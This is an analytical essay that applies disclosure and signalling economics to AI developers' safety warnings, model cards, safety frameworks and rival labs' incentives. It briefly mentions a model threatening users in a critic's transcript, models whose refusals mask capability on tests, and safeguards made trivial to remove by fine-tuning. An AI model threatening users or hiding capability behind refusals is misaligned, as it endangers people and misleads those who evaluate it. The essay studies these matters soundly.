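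In the two-audience model, each of these accusations corresponds to a change in the developer's payoffs. Advertising raises what investors pay for a false warning. Distraction adds a benefit that the developer receives whether or not the warning is true. If keeping legislators away from copyright were worth 2 to the developer in the original example, a false warning would earn it 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and it would always warn. Regulatory capture, in which a company obtains rules that favour it, turns the cost of regulation into a gain.

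If one of these charges were right about the size of the benefit, the company's warning would carry no information, and a listener should go back to what she believed before hearing it, not conclude that AI is safe. Jones himself calls the risk of AI systems building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure serious. He was writing for Pull the Plug, a campaign group that asks its readers for donations, so his claims about everyday harms need the same scrutiny.

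Investors may be willing to pay for false warnings and still hear only true ones, as in the original example. Serazio himself says that the risks can be real and the warnings can still be advertising, "intentional or not". If the advertising is unintentional, it doesn't influence whether a company issues a warning, so it gives a listener no direct reason to discount one. It may still affect which founders she hears from, because investors who are impressed by danger will give more money to frightened founders than to calm ones, and the frightened founders will end up running the largest companies.

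In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers use milder words about AI risk with the press than in private. Someone using fear to sell a product would probably do the reverse. The pattern looks more like subversion, in which regulators or customers deter people from being frank in public. But this is one man's account, and people at a safety-minded company may also gain standing among colleagues by sounding worried.

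Legum also doubts the warnings because he finds Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing down. But a sincere company might behave this way under the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In that model, each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed creates, and one lab's restraint doesn't change what the others gain from going fast. A company that believed its own warnings could reasonably keep racing while asking for a rule that bound everyone. A company that didn't believe them could do the same, so a company's speed is weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

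Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues instead that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. This could be true even if everyone who spread the fear were sincere and correct about the danger, so the argument concerns how to respond to warnings, not whether to believe them.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

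Alexander calls the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues, among other things, that the leaders' fears are older than their companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion of the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of AI safety. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped rival developers could be brought to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

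Even if Amodei's fear is sincere, his general worry in 2013 is not evidence that AI could take over the internet within a year, and his estimates may have drifted since he began running a company.

The history can also be explained without the danger being real, because people who already feared AI founded the companies. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 would be deeply afraid if the danger were real and 100 if it were not. A randomly chosen researcher's fear would then have a likelihood ratio of 2. But if frightened researchers are ten times as likely as the others to found a company, perhaps because they take AI's power more seriously, the probability that a founder is frightened is 0.71 if the danger is real and 0.53 if it is not. The ratio drops to about 1.4, even though every founder is sincere and spoke up long before there was money in it.

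Fear of AI did give people a reason to build it. Alexander (2026) writes in *Against SURA* that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a worldwide pause was unlikely. They prepared for a race in which safety-minded companies would take the lead and use it, at the last moment, to make the technology safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who simply want to build AI fast, since both groups believe they are the good guys and must therefore get there first.

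If Alexander's account is right, a founder who fears AI and thinks the world is safer with his company in front has to attract investors because of that fear. Proof that the fear is sincere therefore does not remove his stake in the conclusion.

### Would a plot defeat itself?

Alexander also argues that these plots, if they existed, would be "incredibly dumb". This argument would help a listener more than proof of sincerity, because it directly addresses how often companies would raise the alarm if there were no danger. In the original example, the argument corresponds to the claim that regulation costs more than the 2 that investors pay for a false warning.

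Whether Alexander's argument holds depends on what companies expect governments to do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules and saw a slowdown as a threat in itself, since China would not pause. A company that foresaw this response could call for regulation knowing it was unlikely to follow. The argument would be stronger if the government had been eager to act.

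Some people in the industry don't warn about AI risk, which counts in favour of those who do. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, and says he is not worried. If alarm were an easy and reliable way to impress investors, LeCun could use it too. But his choice not to may only show that companies have different stakes, since regulation would cost some of them much more than others.

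### Researchers without a company to promote

Alexander's remaining argument is that experts with no company affiliation are just as concerned. The longest-running evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Across several versions of the question, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey that Alexander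 cites, more than half saw at least that chance, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

The results depend on who answers. In the study of the public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the same question beforehand. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey of researchers might itself lean towards alarm. Grace and colleagues tested for bias in who took part, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* Grace argues that critics underrate the survey's methods because they misunderstand them.

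*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that used a different question and gives a very different impression. In the summer of 2024, the team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They were asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% of answers named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human aims or under control. When asked about risks and benefits overall, 87% of respondents said the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

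The two results are compatible. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. AI Impacts asked about probability, and the London team asked what was uppermost in people's minds. Each team's choice of question suited its outlook. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the AI Impacts surveys, but they also argue that policymakers should turn from speculative risks to the social harms that already concern the public.

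The London survey also contains the comparison that Alexander's argument needs, between academic and industry researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that about the same proportion of each group named existential risk. If company pay or loyalty made people exaggerate the danger, industry researchers should have named it more often. But this evidence is weak, because fewer than a quarter of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, so the industry figure probably rests on fewer than thirty people. Affiliation did seem to matter on a question that touched the companies' interests more directly. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, while academics were more likely to want creators to give explicit permission.

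*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest survey in November. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The question was about policy, though, and a researcher could want a slowdown because of unemployment or cybercrime without expecting extinction.

These surveys are good evidence that concern about catastrophe isn't confined to people who profit from it. They would show that the companies are right only if the researchers surveyed knew something about the danger. They also don't make a company's warning more informative, because a company with a strong enough motive would issue it regardless of what academics believed. Academics and company staff aren't fully independent sources either, since they read the same papers and often move between the same jobs.

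### A warning to a rival

Competing developers have the most to lose from believing a false alarm. If a rival slows down after hearing a warning, the company that issued it gains a lead whether or not the danger exists. If the original example includes such a rival and the lead is worth 2, a false warning earns the company 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The company will therefore always warn, and investors and regulators, like the rival, can no longer believe it. The warning becomes credible to investors and regulators again if everyone knows that the rival won't slow down, because the company then has no lead to gain.

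Governments suspect each other in the same way. When American companies appealed for a slowdown in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. Because a lab benefits when its competitor slows down, the competitor may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk. In that case, even good evidence fails to produce joint action.

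The paper finds that labs can fall into a *hysteresis trap*, in which they demand too much evidence of danger before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Hysteresis means that what happens now depends on what happened before. Suppose, for example, that a safety project would save each lab an expected loss of 20 times the probability of danger. The project costs a lab 10 if its rival keeps racing, but only 2 if the rival starts one too. A lab acting alone will wait until the probability reaches 50%, although both would gain from acting together at anything above 10%. At 30%, each lab expects to lose 6 by racing and would lose only 2 in a joint project, yet neither will go first. If they had already started their projects when the danger looked greater, both would continue at 30%. But if both are still racing, a warning that raises their estimate from 5% to 30% won't change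 what they do, even if they believe it completely.

A lab that wants to shock its rival into action may be tempted to share only its most alarming results. The ICML paper finds that this can undermine trust in all the evidence the labs share. Selective reporting makes the results weaker evidence, just as it does when drug companies publish only their successful trials. Suppose a warning system has 20 independent tests, each of which sounds an alarm 20% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not. An alarm from a single test has a likelihood ratio of 4, but the ratio falls to about 1.5 if the lab can pick from all 20. The rival sees only one alarming result and cannot tell how many others the lab left out, so it will discount an honest lab's evidence as well.

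According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence for itself. One reason is that an exaggeration then gains the lab very little time. If a lab values each month of lead at 1 point and loses 4 points when caught, a false warning benefits it only if the rival needs more than four months to check it. However, the lab furthest ahead is likely to meet a new danger first, and its rivals may be many months from building a model on which they could repeat the test. By the time they can confirm the warning, they may have a model with the same danger.

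A confirmed danger doesn't necessarily slow anyone down, either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that even a limited disaster would do little to reduce the pressure to race unless it led to new liability rules or an agreement to share the winnings. Such a disaster could even speed up labs that rated their own prospects above their rivals'. In Gan's model, three racing labs pass through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, but a common limit on the share of resources they devote to research would extend that period to 69 months. The labs would also slow to that pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead.

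## Publishing evidence, and what silence should be taken to mean

A developer that has tested its model can publish verifiable results instead of asking the public to take its word. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that someone with such evidence may end up revealing all of it, good and bad, because others draw conclusions from omissions.

### The unravelling argument

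Suppose five developers have measured the safety of their models on a scale from 1 to 5, and each got a different score. Customers know this but don't know which developer got which score. Each developer wants customers to think its model is as safe as possible.

If nobody publishes, customers treat every model as a 3, the average, so the developer with the 5 does better by publishing. The four remaining models then average 2.5, so the developer with the 4 publishes too. The remaining three average 2, so the developer with the 3 publishes. Customers then value the last two models at 1.5, so the developer with the 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with the 1 stays silent, and customers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this *unravelling*.

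The same reasoning applies to vague statements. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can say anything true about his product, however imprecise, and finds that the buyer assumes the worst that his words allow. If a developer says its model scores "at least 3", customers treat it as a 3, so a developer whose model scores 4 has to say so.

The argument assumes that evidence cannot be faked, that publishing has no downside for the sender, that everyone knows the sender has evidence, and that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives more general conditions, including a sender that always wants to push the audience's response in the same direction. With AI, all of these assumptions are doubtful.

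### Developers with nothing to publish

A silent developer may not have run the test. Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers withhold forecasts, even when releasing them would not hurt their firms' earnings, because investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Suppose safety is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of all developers have no evidence about their own model and no way to prove that they have none. Let T be the public's estimate of a silent developer's safety. A developer with evidence will publish if its score is above T and stay silent if it is below. The silent group then contains the half with no evidence, whose average safety is ½, and a further T/2 of all developers, who are hiding scores that average T/2. The public's estimate has to equal the average of the whole group:

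T = (½ × ½ + ½T × ½T) / (½ + ½T)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Of 1,000 developers, 500 have nothing to publish, 207 hide a score below 0.41, and 293 publish.

If the share with no evidence is p instead of one half, the equation gives T = √p / (1 + √p). The table shows how the meaning of silence changes with p. Before hearing anything, the public would give any developer a 20% chance of being among the least safe fifth.

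| Developers with no evidence | Others stay silent below | Silent developers hiding a score | Chance that a silent developer is in the least safe fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% | 92% |

When few developers run a test, a missing result means almost nothing, but when nearly all of them run it, a missing result strongly suggests that the developer is hiding a bad one. Even if only one developer in a hundred has an honest reason for not publishing a result, the least safe 9% of the others can still withhold theirs and claim the same reason.

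What an audience can infer from silence therefore depends heavily on whether it knows which tests were run. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A developer that listed every test it had run, even without the results, would make its omissions much easier to interpret.

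### Results that are costly to publish

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling is also incomplete if publishing is costly. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a simple version. Suppose every developer has evidence and publishing costs c, measured on the same scale as safety. A developer with a score of exactly T gets T − c by publishing and the silent group's average, T/2, by saying nothing, so it is indifferent when T = 2c. If c is 0.1, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent, and if c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

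Publishing evidence has some ordinary drawbacks, such as using staff time, delaying a launch and helping competitors. With AI, it could also help attackers, since a detailed account of how a model designed a pathogen or broke into a network could serve as instructions.

Smith notes the common criticism that the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model should depend on what the firm has found. This makes a large difference for AI. If publishing a dangerous result would help attackers and publishing a clean one would not, developers with clean results can publish freely, so silence still points to danger. Security is a better excuse for silence when the test itself is sensitive. For example, a developer would withhold test questions about how to make pathogens whatever its model scored on them. It could still publish the score or say whether the model had crossed a preset threshold, and there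 are ways to prove a dangerous finding to outsiders without publishing it.

Publishing also doesn't benefit developers as a group, because the public's estimates average 0.5 either way. With c at 0.1, four-fifths of developers each lose 0.1 by publishing to avoid being mistaken for the rest. Developers would be better off on average if they could agree never to publish, although the public would learn less. This is a reason to be cautious when a whole industry agrees that some kind of result is too sensitive or burdensome to release.

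### Results that please investors and alarm regulators

The five developers all wanted to look safe, but a frontier developer may want to look powerful to investors without looking so powerful that regulators step in. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news prompts another party to act in a way that harms the firm. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm publishes only middling results.

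Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and every developer has measured it. Investors pay in proportion to the capability they expect. Regulators impose costs of 0.6 if they expect capability above 0.8. In one equilibrium, developers publish only scores between 0.43 and 0.8. Investors value a silent developer at 0.43, and regulators leave it alone. Yet nearly a third of the silent developers have models above 0.8, the ones regulators most want to know about. Investors and regulators cannot tell these models from the weak ones, even though publishing is free and everyone knows the results exist.

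### True results that mislead

Developers rarely need to fake evidence, because they can choose what to show. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data. In equilibrium, the salesman reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. Similarly, if a developer runs ten tests and reports its three best scores, 92, 90 and 88, a reader should assume the other seven are no higher than 88. If each score was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, those seven would average about 44, and the model's overall average would be about 58. The reader can make this correction only if she knows the developer ran ten tests.

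A developer can also run a weak test and report it honestly. Suppose a thorough search for a dangerous ability finds it 90% of the time when it exists, a quick search finds it 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean result from either search, the developer can truthfully say "We tested for this and found nothing." But a reader who initially sees a 10% chance that the ability exists should lower that estimate to 1.1% if the search was thorough, and only to 7.2% if it was quick.

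### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. A computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it only to the sender, who could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. This is the five-developer example with money at stake, so in theory senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the sender says nothing.

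Over 45 rounds, senders revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s. Receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed 2.2 to 2.3 on average when the sender was silent, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 after silence, while the true average of the hidden numbers was 2.6.

Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they thought other people were doing. Senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond to silence, but receivers underestimated how often senders revealed middling numbers. In one treatment, receivers thought senders had revealed 28% of the 2s, when the figure was 43%, so they overestimated the numbers that silent senders were hiding. Multiplying the payments by ten didn't make receivers any more accurate. Many people who were shrewd about hiding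 numbers as senders were still naive as receivers.

Learning the secret number after every round did help. Receivers who got this feedback had almost stopped guessing too high by the last 15 rounds. Showing people statistics on how often senders had revealed each number made no significant difference.

People outside the laboratory seem to make the same mistake. Jin and colleagues cite research on films that studios withheld from critics before release. These films tend to be worse, but audiences did not fully allow for this. Jin and colleagues also cite a study that found lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings.

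Readers of AI safety reports are more like the participants who got no feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out. When readers assume that unpublished results are better than they are, developers with mediocre results benefit from hiding them, which encourages more silence.

### What developers' safety reports leave out

When developers release a new model, they often publish a *system card* or *model card* that describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using filters to block harmful questions or answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, checked whether developers had tested their models with safeguards on, off, or both. The team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group.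 All the models it reviewed are now old.

| Developer and model | Dangerous-ability tests reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | With safeguards off and on, with scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | On a "low-refusal" version only, as thresholds crossed or not crossed |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | With safeguards on only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence reporting no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users, with no word on safeguards |
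| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | A brief check of how often the model complied with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None |

A test with safeguards on measures how well the model refuses. If it refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon, an ordinary user will probably not get that help. But the model might refuse just as often whether or not it was able to help, so the refusal rate is almost no guide to what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its safeguards. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on data of their choice, which made the safeguards trivial to remove.

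Anthropic's reports covered tests run only with safeguards off, so they gave evidence about what its models could do, but not about how well the safeguards would stop people from using those capabilities.

Test names can also mislead. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. If a model can answer half the questions in a test but refuses 40% of them, it will score about 30%, and a reader may mistake the refusals for inability.

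The o1 report shows that a leading developer could run and publish both kinds of test, which weakens the excuse that no such evidence could exist. It doesn't prove that a competitor had the same evidence and hid it. Jin and colleagues mention an older theory that sellers sometimes avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. A developer that skips a test for this reason can truthfully say that it has no results to withhold.

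A late report is also evidence, and it becomes stronger evidence as the delay grows. Suppose 70% of reports with clean results are ready when the model launches, compared with 40% of those with troubling results. A report missing on launch day then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, which raises a 10% estimate of trouble to 18%. If 5% of the clean reports and 30% of the troubling ones are still missing after customers have used the model for three months, the ratio is 6 and the estimate is 40%. This holds even if troubling results are late only because they take longer to check.

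### What an omission justifies

When a developer publishes no result for a test, a reader has reason to lower her estimate of how the model would do on it. She can conclude that the model did badly only if she has good reason to think that the developer ran the test, could easily have published the result and wanted to look good on it. Even then, she can't tell how badly it did. A missing cybersecurity result is also weak evidence about how the model would do on biological weapons tests, unless the developer habitually leaves out bad results.

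Always assuming the worst from silence would be a mistake. Smith notes that company managers publish bad news more often than these models can explain, possibly because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Some AI developers probably do the same, and some gaps in what they publish are oversights.

The same reasoning applies to promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best commitments of all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies committed to on paper, which may differ from what they do, and Stelling and colleagues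 acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that had such auditors could easily say so and would look better for it, so unravelling should work well here, and the seven probably have no such arrangement or only a weak one. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. That silence is harder to interpret, because publishing a definite limit would bind the company later, which even a careful company might not want.

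Many of the documents also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. Milgrom's buyer would give such phrases the weakest meaning the words allow. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. A deletion is more informative than an ordinary gap because readers know the company once thought it could make the promise.

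This study needs the same scrutiny. It comes from SaferAI, whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic, the company with the highest score. But SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check them. Its choice of criteria is harder to check, since a different list might have changed the ranking.

### Critics who show only the worst

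A critic who wants people to think a model is dangerous has the opposite incentives to the developer. Milgrom's salesman shows his best results, and such a critic would show the most alarming ones. A reader who sees one failed benchmark should ask how many benchmarks the critic ran, and assume that the model did better on the others.

Suppose a critic holds 1,000 conversations with a model and publishes the one in which it threatens the user. If the model makes threats in one of every 1,000 conversations, the critic has a 63% chance of finding at least one example. If it does so in one of every 100, he is practically certain to find one. He is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to have a transcript to publish if the fault is common than if it is rare. If he had also reported that he found one example in 1,000 attempts, readers would have had a fair estimate of the rate.

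One transcript can still prove that the model is capable of making threats. If the developer has said that it never makes them, the transcript refutes that claim, even if the critic picked the example carefully. But the critic also has to publish the instructions he gave the model, because a threat from a model that was told to play a villain is much weaker evidence than a threat made during ordinary office work.

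Critics' silence is also evidence. In the Dye example, a critic who has evidence half the time will publish it only if the danger is above 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. When he publishes nothing, the public should lower its estimate of the danger from 0.5 to 0.41. In practice, people notice alarming reports but rarely see that a critic who tests every major model has published nothing about the latest one.

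A developer and a critic can reveal more together than either would alone. Suppose each independently has an even chance of having evidence about the same model, and publishing is free. In equilibrium, the developer publishes any safety score above 0.5 and the critic publishes any score below it. The public learns the exact score half the time, compared with 29% of the time if only one of them could publish. If both are silent, the public's estimate should stay at 0.5.

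This benefit can disappear if publishing is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that adding a second sender may then make each reveal less and can leave the audience worse off. A critic may skip an expensive test if he expects the developer to publish its own, and the developer may skip its test if it expects the critic to publish.

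### How mandatory disclosure changes the meaning of silence

If a law requires developers to run a particular test and publish the result, they can no longer excuse their silence by saying they have no evidence. If the law reduced the share of developers without evidence from 50% to 10%, fewer would stay silent, and silence would be a stronger sign of poor safety. In the Dye example, the chance that a silent developer was in the least safe fifth would rise from 28% to 63%. Publishing would also stop being a sign of confidence, because developers with poor results would have to publish too.

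The law has this effect only if it specifies which test to run. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. A developer can therefore comply by choosing a method that suits it, and readers then have to judge that choice instead of the developer's silence.

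If a developer gives a document to regulators but doesn't publish it, the public can infer less from its absence, because the developer hasn't hidden it from everyone. According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, while companies that sign the EU code supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. Required documents can also have gaps. Smith cites research showing that American companies often black out parts of the contracts they must file with the securities regulator.

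Some companies will break the rule, and making them compensate customers may not help. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) studies sellers who must pay damages if they are caught withholding information. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more attractive to the seller. In the example with half of developers uninformed, expected damages equal to half of what the customer overpaid would raise the silence threshold from 0.41 to 0.45. The result depends on the money going to buyers, and other legal penalties can work differently.

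Jin and colleagues conclude that disclosure may have to be mandatory where buyers get little feedback about what sellers withheld, a condition that fits AI safety well. But a developer that has to publish can still make its report hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure*, another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time and benefited, because receivers made systematic mistakes in working them out. Similarly, most readers of a system card that runs to hundreds of pages may miss the result that matters most, even if the developer left nothing out.

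## Acts that cost an insincere claimant more than a sincere one

Published test results can show what a model did, but not what its developers believe about it or intend to do next. To judge whether a warning or reassurance is just sales talk, people often look at what the speaker has given up for it. A sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity when an insincere speaker would have been less likely to make it.

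### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, shows how a difference in costs can make a signal credible. It explains how a degree can raise a worker's pay even if it teaches nothing useful. In a simple version of his example, able workers produce output worth 2 and other workers produce output worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to people with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. Qualifying costs able workers 0.75 and the others 1.5, so only able workers do it, and employers are right to treat the degree as evidence of ability.

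If employers asked for only 0.8 units, qualifying would cost 0.4 or 0.8, everyone would study, and the degree would tell employers nothing. If they asked for 2.5, it would cost 1.25 or 2.5, and nobody would bother. An act separates the sincere from the insincere only if

cost to the sincere < gain from being believed < cost to the insincere

When the two gain different amounts from being believed, each one's cost has to be compared with its own gain.

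Suppose a developer would lose $300 million in revenue by delaying a new model for six months. If it really fears the model, it expects an immediate launch to cost it $200 million in accidents and lawsuits, so it expects the delay to cost a net $100 million. A developer that is faking its fear expects to lose the full $300 million.

| Gain from being believed | Developer that fears its model | Developer that is faking | What a delay reveals |
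|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Launches | Launches | Nobody delays |
| $200 million | Delays | Launches | The developer is afraid |
| $400 million | Delays | Delays | Nothing |

In the last row, both developers give up $300 million in revenue, and a listener learns nothing from it.

A listener rarely knows exactly how much the developer stands to gain. If the gain could be anything from zero to $400 million, a frightened developer will delay 75% of the time and a faking one 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a 50% belief in the developer's sincerity to 75%. If the delay cost both developers the same, the ratio would be 1, whatever the amount. The ratio would also be 1 if the faking developer's gain could be anything up to $1.2 billion, because that developer would then also delay 75% of the time.

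People may give credit for effort even when it doesn't distinguish sincere claimants from insincere ones. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment with promises that took different amounts of effort to make. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't believe the laborious promises were more reliable.

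A signal that takes no effort to send can also be useful at first and then stop working as people copy it. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes job platforms where freelancers could state how many hours they had available. Employers found the statements useful at first. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed at least 30 hours a week, however busy they were, and those who claimed full-time availability accepted barely more invitations than the rest. Written safety policies may become less informative in the same way. A long and thoughtful policy used to be some evidence that whoever wrote it had thought hard about safety, but as *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* points out, generative AI greatly reduces the effort needed to produce such signals.

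### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) distinguishes the same four by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later conduct.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | An example from CSET |
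|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Building facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Keeping account of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret |

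Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think sunk and instalment costs would do little, because an aggressive country has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does. A developer that promises not to abuse a lead in AI faces the same difficulty. Suppose trust is worth 10 to a developer that will keep the promise and 50 to one that plans to break it once it is far enough ahead. The honest developer would give up at most 10 to be trusted, and the dishonest one would be willing to give up the same amount.

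A reducible cost could separate an honest developer from a dishonest one. If each had to deposit 60 and got it back only by keeping its promise, the honest developer would lose little, while the dishonest one would lose 60 to gain 50 from breaking its promise. Patell and Guest consider such a deposit among the more promising options, but warn that a decisive lead in AI could be worth more than any deposit a country would agree to make.

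The standard theory of costly signals assumes that the sender's intentions stay the same. But a company can change its chief executive, or its chief executive may want different things once he has more power. A sacrifice made in 2022 is therefore weaker evidence of a company's intentions in 2026 than one it is still making.

A tied-hands promise works only if breaking it would hurt the claimant. Anthropic has amended the core principle of its safety policy as competition has grown. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). But a sincere developer might also drop a promise that its competitors had refused to match. It would help to know whether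 the old wording was about to delay a particular model, because then the company would have given up the promise just when keeping it became expensive. Courts can penalize companies for breaking some promises, but this one was backed mostly by the company's reputation.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had an early version of its Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not launch Claude until March 2023. CSET treats the delay as an instalment cost, since Anthropic gave up possible revenue each month it waited, and argues that it made the company's commitment to safety more credible. CSET considers the detailed safety report OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 a weaker signal, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had already pushed competitors to hurry their own safety reviews. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET paper, sat on OpenAI's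 board at the time, so praising a competitor ran against her apparent interest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the same explanation. According to NDTV, he said an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

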